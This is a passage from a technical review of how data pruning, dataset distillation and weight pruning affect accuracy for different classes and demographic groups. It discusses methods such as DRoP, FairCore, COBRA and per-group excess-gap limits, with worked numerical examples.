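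Selecting the data takes about 1.1 times as much computation as ordinary training on the full dataset, and the final model then gets as many updates as it would with all the data. A team that trains once therefore saves storage but no computing time.

The method also assumes that the feature a network learns first is misleading. All four datasets satisfy this assumption by design. On ordinary data, the easiest feature to learn may be a good one, and the high-loss cluster would then contain mislabelled and unusual examples instead of a neglected group.

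In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues estimate which training examples cause a model's failures on minority groups and remove only those, whereas balancing the groups can require discarding much of the dataset.

### Quotas for known groups

Class quotas can't correct for a spurious feature, such as the background of a photo, on their own. Choosing examples at random within each class leaves the mix of backgrounds the same. Keeping a larger share of the water birds makes the model answer "water bird" more often, which helps water birds on land but hurts land birds on water.

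Vysogorets and colleagues nevertheless found that DRoP, their method of setting quotas by error rate, greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. DRoP performed about as well as specialised training methods that use the full dataset. They appear to have set a quota for each of the four groups rather than for the two classes, since they describe DRoP as pruning the easy groups and protecting the weak ones. Setting quotas by group requires a group label for every training image.

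DRoP's average accuracy fell steeply at 40% density and below, but mainly because of how Vysogorets and colleagues computed it. They followed the usual practice for Waterbirds and weighted each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which gives the two bias-aligning groups 95% of the weight. Suppose that pruning lowers accuracy by 5 points on each of these groups and raises it by 30 points on each of the other two. The weighted average then falls by 3.25 points. But in the test set, half of each class is on each background, so the share of test images classified correctly rises by 12.5 points. When they measured accuracy as this unweighted share, DRoP again compared well with the other pruning methods.

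*FairCore* approaches known groups through theory. Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, consider methods that choose a small weighted subset to approximate the loss on the whole dataset. They prove that such a subset of size m leaves group j with an excess risk of at least the order of

σ_j² ρ_j / m.

A group's excess risk is its expected loss minus the lowest attainable expected loss. The imbalance ratio ρ_j is the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group, and σ_j² is presumably the variance within the group.

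A group that makes up 5% of the data has an imbalance ratio of 20, and the other 95% has a ratio of 1.05. If the variances are equal, the bound for the small group is therefore 19 times as high. A subset of m = 1,000 examples that keeps the original proportions has 50 from the small group, which is equal to m/ρ_j. The small group's bound is then σ_j²/50, so it falls with the group's own sample size at the usual rate.

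The bound can't hold for every dataset, because two groups may differ only in something irrelevant to the label. Each example then helps both groups equally, and the small group's excess risk depends on all 1,000 examples. The chest X-rays that Alloula and colleagues studied came close to this case, since accuracy for older patients hardly depended on how many of them were in the training data. In dataset distillation, according to *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, the bias depends on where the groups lie in the model's internal representation as well as on their size.

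FairCore's remedy is to require a good approximation for each group as well as for the whole. For k groups and an error of at most δ in each, a subset of the following order is enough:

(k d / δ²) · log(k B / δ).

d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is, and B is presumably a limit on the loss. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the original dataset. Halving the permitted error requires more than four times as many examples, and doubling the number of groups more than doubles the size of the subset. Bukkapatnam and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on k and δ in the worst case.

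The formula is of little use as a guide to actual subset sizes. A linear classifier with 768 input features has a VC dimension of 769. With four groups and δ = 0.1, the first factor alone is 307,600, far more than the number of examples in Waterbirds. Neural networks generally have much higher VC dimensions.

Bukkapatnam and colleagues tested FairCore on three collections of language tasks: AmericasNLP (indigenous languages of the Americas), MasakhaNER 2.0 (African languages) and IndicGLUE (Indian languages). At 10% density, FairCore's largest gains in worst-group accuracy were 14.2 points over random selection and 6.5 points over GradMatch, the best of the other methods, but its typical gains were smaller.

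Average accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but the test used only five seeds. With five paired runs, an average drop is significant only if it exceeds about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences. If that standard deviation is one point, an average loss of one point would not be significant.

Group labels also don't guarantee that balancing will help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) examined intensive care records, where a hospital can enlarge its training set with data from other hospitals. Adding data from the hospital with the most patients from an underrepresented group did not reliably raise accuracy for that group. The study concerns adding data rather than pruning it, but it used real patient records instead of images built to contain a known bias.

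### Pruning text with swapped gender words

When a text dataset lacks matching examples for different groups, researchers can sometimes create them. Counterfactual data augmentation doubles the dataset by copying every training sentence and swapping the gender words in the copy, so that "he explained the situation to her" becomes "she explained the situation to him". The copy keeps the original label, which teaches the model that gender shouldn't affect the answer.

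Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, prune the enlarged dataset with a score modelled on EL2N. Instead of comparing a prediction with the label, they compare the model's raw outputs f for a sentence s and its swapped copy s′:

GE = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖₂.

If the outputs for "not sexist" and "sexist" are (1.0, 0.5) for the original and (0.2, 1.3) for the copy, the score is about 1.13. A sentence without gender words is identical to its copy, so its score is zero. Zayed and colleagues compute the scores after one epoch, keep the share of copies with the highest scores, and add a random share of the original sentences. They try several combinations of the two shares and choose the fairest.

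They tested this with the language models BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of sexist or toxic comments, using five seeds. On all three, training on the pruned data, which had no more than half of the examples, gave fairer models than full augmentation. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, fell by at most 3% compared with the original biased models.

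Much of the saving probably comes from removing copies that add nothing. The Twitter dataset has 16,907 tweets but only 1,617 gendered pronouns, so many of the copies must be exact duplicates, even though names and words such as "king" also count as gender words.

One of their fairness measures, demographic parity, is 1 minus the difference between the rates at which the model flags sentences before and after the swap. If it flags 30% of the original test sentences and 26% of the swapped ones, demographic parity is 0.96. A model that flagged everything would score 1. The measure shows whether gender words change how often the model flags sentences, not whether it is equally accurate on comments about women and men. The test sentences are also built from templates, so they are simpler than real comments.

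### Filtering web-scale data

Datasets collected from the web can contain billions of images or pages, usually without class labels, so engineers can't set class quotas or check per-class accuracy. Instead, they use blocklists to remove pages with certain words, quality filters to remove examples with low scores, and deduplication to remove near-copies. Like class-agnostic selection, a quality filter with one threshold keeps unequal shares of groups whose scores differ.

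Several audits have measured how unequally filtering removes text from different groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages. C4's blocklist had removed 42% of the pages that an automatic classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. A group's share of a dataset is multiplied by the group's survival rate divided by the overall survival rate. African American English kept 58% of its pages, compared with roughly 94% for the bulk of the collection, so its already tiny share fell by nearly two fifths.

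Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a filter for image-caption pairs in DataComp, a benchmark for choosing training data. The filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image, and drops low-scoring pairs. It excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of the affected groups were underrepresented before filtering.

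Both audits counted what the filters removed, but those counts don't show how accurate models trained on the remaining data would be. In the experiments on labelled data, the share of a group that was removed did not determine accuracy on that group. Random pruning removed equal shares of the groups in Waterbirds, yet accuracy on the worst group fell by 19 points. On CelebA at 40% density, every blond man stayed in the training set, but accuracy on that group depended heavily on which other faces remained.

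In *FairDeDup* (2024), Slyman, Lee and colleagues trained models similar to CLIP on deduplicated versions of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. SemDeDup, a standard method, groups images with similar embeddings and keeps one from each set of near-copies. FairDeDup changes only which copy it keeps, favouring images that improve the representation of groups the user has described in words. Models trained on FairDeDup's output scored consistently better than models trained on SemDeDup's on fairness measures from FairFace and FACET, two image collections with demographic annotations, and performed about as well on general benchmarks.

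The comparison shows that the choice of which near-copies to keep can affect how a model treats different groups, even when two methods remove similar amounts of data. Choosing with groups in mind requires someone to name the groups in advance, and CLIP-style embeddings must represent them well enough for the method to recognise them. Fazla and Hashemi found that the Waterbirds images with the most similar CLIP embeddings often shared a background but showed quite different birds, which is a reason for caution about relying on these embeddings.

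## Unequal accuracy loss in compressed models and limits on each group's loss

Weight pruning makes a model smaller by removing parameters, whereas data pruning removes training examples. The usual method, magnitude pruning, ranks a network's weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero, often in steps during training so that the remaining weights can adjust. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Magnitude pruning applies the same criterion to every weight, just as class-agnostic selection does to every training example, and people mostly judge the result by average accuracy.

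Unlike data pruning, model compression keeps every training example but reduces the network's capacity to fit them. A class can therefore lose accuracy without losing any examples, so a class quota wouldn't protect it. Researchers have instead changed the training loss or how they choose which weights to remove. One remedy limits how much more accuracy a group may lose than the average, and could in principle also apply to data pruning.

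### Classes and images that lose most

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels. For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then used a t-test to check whether pruning had changed the difference. They also tested quantisation, which keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer bits.

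| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes (of 1,000) with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

With a significance level of 0.05, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance even if compression affected none of them. The 68 classes that passed at 30% sparsity are therefore weak evidence of an effect. At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by less than 2 points, but 372 classes passed, which is much stronger evidence.

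Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation causes less unequal harm than pruning, because it affected 119 classes while pruning to 90% sparsity affected 637. This conclusion holds when the two methods save similar amounts of memory, but not when they have the same overall accuracy. Storing 8 bits per weight instead of 32 saves 75% of the memory. Removing 70% of the weights saves at most about as much, but it affected three times as many classes. At the same overall accuracy of 76.46%, quantisation affected more classes than pruning did.

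*What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2020), a workshop version of the study, reports that more of the affected classes were above the average change in accuracy than below it, but that the losses relative to that average were larger than the gains. This is partly because every ImageNet class has the same number of test images, so deviations from the average change add up to zero. If fewer classes fall below the average, they must fall further.

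The 2019 study also looked for individual images that pruning affects. An image is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differs from that of the 30 full ones. At 90% sparsity, 10.27% of ImageNet's test images were PIEs. The full networks classified 39.81% of these correctly, compared with 76.75% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. About 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Weight pruning thus seems to affect the same mixture of hard and mislabelled images that gets high difficulty scores.

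Some of these predictions would probably have changed without any pruning. Storing the weights with 16 bits hardly altered overall accuracy but produced 2,019 PIEs, and removing 30% of the weights produced 1,819. About 2,000 images may be near-ties, where any new set of 30 networks can change the majority prediction. Removing 90% of the weights produced 5,136 PIEs, so perhaps 3,000 of those are due to the pruning itself.

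In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), networks classified CelebA's faces as blond or not blond. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. The paper gives relative changes, which look different when one converts them to rates:

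| Error | Men, full | Men, pruned | Women, full | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond, labelled not blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |

The increase of almost 50% amounts to one extra error per 200 men without blond hair. Blond men, the smallest group in the training set, lost fewer points of recall than blond women (5.3 against 7.7) but a larger fraction of the recall they had. The conclusion that compression consistently hurts underrepresented groups most therefore depends on the measure. The contrast by age is clearer, since the total error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.7% for older men but only from 2.3% to 2.5% for younger men.

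### When pruning widens or narrows the gaps

*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies datasets with equal class sizes. It compares the accuracy on a class, R, with the overall accuracy, A, using the normalised recall balance, (R − A)/A.

Their example has two classes with accuracies of 90% and 70%, which pruning lowers to 70% and 50%. Each class loses 20 points, so the gap between them stays at 20 points. But the balance grows in size from 10/80 to 10/60, a factor of 4/3, which they call intensification. The argument for the relative measure is that accuracy on the weaker class, now 50%, is no better than guessing between two options.

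Good and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, removed between 50% and 98% of the weights, and compared the relative gaps before and after. The gaps narrowed at low sparsity and widened at high sparsity, where the widening was greater in smaller networks and on CIFAR-100 than in larger networks and on CIFAR-10. When they removed weights at random, the gaps narrowed at every sparsity, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself widen them. Undecayed Pruning, their own method for ranking weights, slightly reduced the widening.

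They interpret the narrowing at low sparsity as a corrective effect of moderate pruning, since overall accuracy also improved. The extra training after pruning may also have caused it, and regression to the mean would make the gaps appear to shrink. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reported that fine-tuning a vision transformer without pruning changed per-class accuracies by a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and removing 70% of the weights changed them by a further 5.7. At 90% sparsity, the differences between classes were mostly real.

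### Gradients and distance from the decision boundary

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let θ be the original weights, θ′ the pruned ones, and R(a) the increase in the average loss of group a. Expanding the loss around θ gives the bound

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ′ − θ‖ + ½ λ(H_a) · ‖θ′ − θ‖² + smaller terms.

Here g_a and H_a are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the group's loss, and the largest eigenvalue λ(H_a) measures how sharply that loss curves. Pruning moves the weights by the same distance ‖θ′ − θ‖ for every group, so the bound is higher for groups whose loss is steeper or more curved.

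If pruning moves the weights by 0.5, a majority group with a gradient of length 0.02 and a curvature of 0.4 has a bound of 0.06, and a minority group with a gradient of length 0.18 and a curvature of 2 has a bound of 0.34. If heavier pruning moves the weights twice as far, the bounds rise to 0.22 and 1.18, and the difference between them more than triples.

A trained network can still have steep losses for some groups because training brings only the gradient of the total loss to zero. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, then

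0.9 · g_majority + 0.1 · g_minority = 0,

so the minority's gradient is nine times as long and points the opposite way. To first order, a change in the weights that raises the minority's loss by 0.09 lowers the majority's by 0.01. This fits what Tran and colleagues saw on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. As they removed more weights, accuracy on the group labelled White (42% of the images) held steady or even rose, while accuracy on the group labelled Others (7%) fell steeply. But the first-order effect can also favour the minority, if the weights happen to move the other way. With more than two groups, the gradients only have to cancel in total, so a small group needn't have a long one.

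Curvature depends on how close examples are to the decision boundary. For a two-class network that outputs a probability p, the bound on λ(H_a) contains the factor p(1 − p), averaged over the group's examples. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A small change in the weights can move an example near the boundary to the other side, but it rarely changes a confident prediction.

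The bound shows which groups are vulnerable but doesn't predict how much accuracy they will lose. It ignores the direction in which the weights move, and the expansion is accurate only for small changes, while removing 90% of the weights is a large one. In the experiments, though, groups with low accuracy had larger gradient norms and larger curvature.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues train the network so that every group has the same average loss, which also tends to even out the gradients and curvature. They report that larger networks trained this way kept about the same accuracy as ordinary pruned ones. But with a small network on UTKFace at 90% sparsity, applying the remedy after pruning shrank the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5 points and lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% sparsity, accuracy fell by 3 points and the gap didn't shrink.

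### Language models and other recent tests

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) extended the search for PIEs to text. They applied eight pruning methods to BERT and to BiLSTM, an older kind of language network, on four datasets, training 30 networks for each setting. On a set of sentence pairs, pruning BERT with the method that generally lost the least accuracy changed the majority prediction for 3% of the examples at 20% sparsity and 13% at 90%. Accuracy fell much more on PIEs than on the data as a whole, partly because PIEs are defined as the examples whose predictions change.

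When Tropeano and colleagues sorted the training examples by EL2N, PIEs were concentrated among the highest-scoring examples, making up as many as 80% to 100% of them for BERT and up to 70% for BiLSTM. Keep-hardest data pruning therefore retains the examples whose predictions weight pruning is most likely to change. Tropeano and colleagues call these examples the most influential for generalisation and conclude that weight pruning hurts the data that matter most. However, some of the examples are probably mislabelled, and a changed prediction on those may be an improvement.

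Apart from the most common classes, PIEs occurred in each class roughly in proportion to its size, so rarity didn't explain them. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reported a different result for medical images. It tested four pruning methods on two datasets with two architectures, and class frequency correlated strongly with how well a class withstood pruning. The average score didn't show this pattern. The two studies measure different things, because a class can have many changed predictions, some for the better, without losing much accuracy.

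For language models that generate text, the choice of pruning method seems to matter a good deal. Huang and Fayek (2025), in *Less Is More?*, found that it affected the fairness of opinion summaries more than did the calibration data, the sample texts that guide the pruning. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term based on paired inputs to a standard pruning method, so that bias influences which weights it removes. This improved results on two social bias benchmarks across nine language models without lowering general performance. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and still considers the effect of compression on bias an open question, because the effect varies with the method, the field and the group. It cites two direct comparisons on language models, both of which found pruning riskier than quantisation.

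Researchers have also started to define harm to a class in advance. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned intrusion detectors, counts a class as damaged if its recall falls by at least 10 points and by more than twice its normal variation between seeds, in at least three of five seeds. This rule would miss small losses but would rarely count chance variation as damage.

### Dataset distillation

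Distillation, which replaces a dataset with a few synthetic examples, can also favour large groups. Many methods adjust the synthetic examples of a class until their average representation inside a network matches that of the real examples. Suppose a class has two groups that make up 90% and 10% of its examples, and their average representations are 10 units apart. The overall average, which the synthetic examples are adjusted to match, is then 1 unit from the majority's average and 9 from the minority's. The harm arises only if the groups differ in both size and average representation, since two groups with the same average would also share it with the whole class, whatever their sizes.

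*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* proposes a remedy, COBRA, that gives every group equal weight in the target. In the example, this would put the target 5 units from each group. The next table shows the largest accuracy gap between groups within any one class, in points, with overall accuracy in brackets. The distilled sets have 100 synthetic images per class and come from a method that matches average embeddings.

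| Dataset | All real data | Ordinary distillation | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, some images in grey | 49.0 (69.7%) | 82.9 (45.4%) | 9.4 (62.4%) |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 10.3 (97.7%) | 100.0 (70.3%) | 7.6 (97.5%) |
| UTKFace | 43.6 (83.3%) | 48.8 (72.9%) | 32.3 (75.9%) |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 64.0 (72.7%) | 63.5 (65.8%) | 7.9 (74.2%) |

A difference of 100 points means that, for some digit, the model classified every image from one group correctly and every image from another incorrectly. Ordinary distillation widened the gap on three of the four datasets. The paper's claim that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data is too strong, because on BFFHQ, distilling to 100 images per class hardly changed the gap and distilling to 10 reduced it to 44.8 points.

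COBRA produces smaller gaps than training on all the real data, but it uses group labels and the full-data training did not. A fairer comparison would also balance the groups in the real data. Weighting groups equally corrects for differences in their size, but the average can still be far from an unusual group. For example, the equally weighted average of groups at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line is 3.7.

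An earlier method, FairDD, computes a separate loss for each group and averages the losses. If the losses are squared distances, this average has the same optimum as COBRA's target, so differences between the two methods may come partly from implementation. FairDD's gap was 25.2 points on the CIFAR-10 images and 31.0 on UTKFace, where it did slightly better than COBRA.

Vahidian, Wang and colleagues (2025) use no group labels in *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization*. They divide the real data into clusters by assigning each example to the nearest synthetic one. Then they train the network that guides the distillation, aiming to reduce both the average and the highest risk across the clusters. They measure risk as conditional value at risk, which is normally the average of only the worst losses. In their tests, this measure worked best when based on 80%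 of each cluster.

With 50 synthetic images per class, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.0% on MetaShift and from 32.2% to 38.6% on ImageNetBG, which tests changes of background. Average accuracy also rose, by 3.6 points on MetaShift and 3.8 points on ImageNetBG. More than half of each worst-group gain therefore came from a better distilled set overall, and the rest came from a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

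### The excess accuracy gap

Hashemizadeh, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, limit the damage to each group directly. Let Δ be the overall accuracy that a network loses through weight pruning and Δ_g the accuracy it loses on group g. The excess accuracy gap is

ψ_g = Δ_g − Δ.

If overall accuracy falls by 1 point and accuracy on a group falls by 4, that group's excess gap is 3 points, which is above a limit of 2. To meet the limit, the group could lose no more than 3 points. If overall accuracy instead rose by 1 point, the group could lose no more than 1.

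Training then has to solve the problem

minimise L(θ′) subject to ψ_g ≤ ε for every group g,

where L is the average loss of the pruned network and ε is the limit. The gap is relative, so a network could also meet the limit by doing worse on everyone else. If overall accuracy fell by 2 points instead of 1, a group that lost 4 would pass. Minimising the average loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

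Hashemizadeh and colleagues solve the problem by giving each group a penalty weight λ_g, which starts at zero. Training minimises

L(θ′) + Σ λ_g (ψ_g − ε)

over the network's weights, while the penalties move in the direction that increases this sum. After each batch of examples, the program updates every penalty with a step size η:

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η(ψ_g − ε)).

In the example, the group's penalty grows while its excess gap is above 2 points and shrinks when the gap is below 2.

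Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The method therefore updates the network using the rise in loss instead of each drop in accuracy, but it still uses the true accuracies to update the penalties. In effect, a penalised group gets more weight in training. For instance, a group with 5% of the data and a penalty of 0.5 would account for 52.5% of the training loss if no other group had a penalty. Unlike CDB-W, which weights classes by their error, this method gives extra weight only to groups that pruning has harmed too much.

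A single batch is too small to measure the gaps. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images has about one image per class, so each class's measured accuracy would usually be 0% or 100%. The program therefore records whether the network classified each group's most recent examples correctly, and calculates the group's accuracy from those records. This adds almost no overhead to ordinary fine-tuning.

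### How well the limits hold on test data

The next table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with Tran and colleagues' equal-loss remedy, which Hashemizadeh and colleagues improved using the same stored records. Each entry gives the largest excess gap in points, first on the training data and then on the test data.

| Dataset and sparsity | Limit | Ordinary | Equal losses | Limited gaps |
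|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 99% | 2 | 2.3 / 2.1 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 2.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 90% | 3 | 10.0 / 3.1 | 2.4 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 2.3 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 / 3.6 | 8.6 / 3.3 | 2.3 / 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 / 14.3 | 5.7 / 13.3 | 1.6 / 13.8 |

The method met every limit on the training data. On test data, it only just met the limit on FairFace, narrowly missed it on UTKFace at the higher sparsity, and missed it by almost 12 points on CIFAR-100. Overall test accuracy differed by less than a point among the three approaches. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested can fail on new data.

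Chance may account for much of the CIFAR-100 figure, because the test set has only 100 images per class. If pruning harmed all classes equally, and exactly one of the two networks were right on 20% of the images, the change in a class's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The largest excess gap among 100 classes would then be around 11 points on average. The observed gaps of 13 to 14 points are not far above that, and the methods differ from each other by less than their results vary between seeds.

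The UTKFace results show the opposite pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning at 92.5% sparsity left a gap of 30.7 points on the training data but only 3.6 on the test data. The original network had probably memorised many training images of the small groups, and the pruned network could no longer memorise them. Losing memorised answers does little harm to accuracy on new images, so a limit based on training accuracy may partly protect memorisation. An engineer could measure the gaps on held-out images instead, as DRoP does when it sets its class quotas, but small groups have few images to hold out.

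### Three aims for a pruned model

Protecting the worst class, equalising accuracy and limiting extra loss can each favour a different model. Consider invented accuracies for two classes of equal size, before compression and in three compressed versions of the model:

| Model | Easy class | Hard class | Average | Largest excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 65% | 80% | – |
| Version 1 | 93% | 63% | 78% | 0 |
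| Version 2 | 86% | 70% | 78% | 7 |
| Version 3 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 15 |

An engineer who wants to protect the worst class would choose version 2, and one who wants equal accuracy across classes would choose version 3, although both classes do worse there than in version 2. Only version 1 meets a limit of 2 points on the excess gap. Version 2 exceeds the limit because the easy class loses 9 points while the average loses 2. DRoP could exceed it for the same reason, since it takes examples from easy classes to help hard ones.

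One objection to limiting extra loss is that it accepts whatever unfairness the original model had. In the CelebA experiment, the uncompressed networks already missed 63% of blond men, so a compressed model that missed nearly as many could pass the test. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also found that uncompressed models can amplify bias. Losses can also add up over repeated compression. If an engineer compresses a model three times and compares each version only with the one before, a group could fall 6 points behind the average under a 2-point limit.

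Hashemizadeh and colleagues reply that they want to control the harm pruning does, which is a separate problem from the fairness of the original model. They don't claim their method solves every kind of unfairness. Their limit is also easy to interpret, so others can check whether a model meets it, whereas an acceptable difference in loss between groups is hard to define.

The reply is convincing when someone has already found the original model's accuracy acceptable for every group. A company that compresses an approved medical model, for example, has good reason to check whether any group of patients is now worse off. Engineers can combine the aims by setting a minimum accuracy for every group, limiting the excess gap, and always comparing with the first approved model.

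### Applying the limits to data pruning

The same definition of the excess gap applies to data pruning, where Δ and Δ_g are the accuracy lost overall and in group g by training on the pruned set instead of all the data. A limit on the gap is harder to enforce than in weight pruning, where the same training run can measure the gaps and correct them after every batch. An engineer pruning data learns how a selection affects each class only by training a model on it.

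A direct version would start with equal shares, train a model, and measure the gaps. It would then enlarge the quotas of classes that exceed the limit, shrink the others, and retrain, repeating until every class passed. At 30% density, ten rounds would take about as much computation as three full trainings, in addition to the one that provides the reference model. That much computation is worthwhile only if many later runs reuse the subset. If each round used a tenth of the usual epochs, as DRoP's query model does, ten rounds would take about 0.3 of a full training, but briefly trained models may not show the same gaps as the final one.

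Some methods avoid repeated training, but each has a drawback. An engineer can keep the pruned set fixed and apply the penalties during the final run, which changes how much each class counts but can't bring back discarded examples. Updating the selection in every epoch, as Hassan and colleagues do, can bring them back but requires keeping the full dataset in storage. Before any final training, FairCore limits the error in approximating each group's loss, but its guarantee requires very large subsets.

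Some limits may be impossible to meet at the chosen density. If a hard class already keeps all its examples, its quota can't grow, and its excess gap can shrink only if a change in the class mix helps it or the other classes do worse. The engineer would need to keep more data overall, and should also limit the fall in average accuracy so that the program can't meet the limits by lowering accuracy on the other classes.

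Measuring each class's accuracy gap precisely also takes many images. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of a class's images, estimating the gap with a standard error of 1 point requires about 2,000 held-out images of that class. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, including training images, so it would be too small to check a 2-point limit on each class's accuracy loss.
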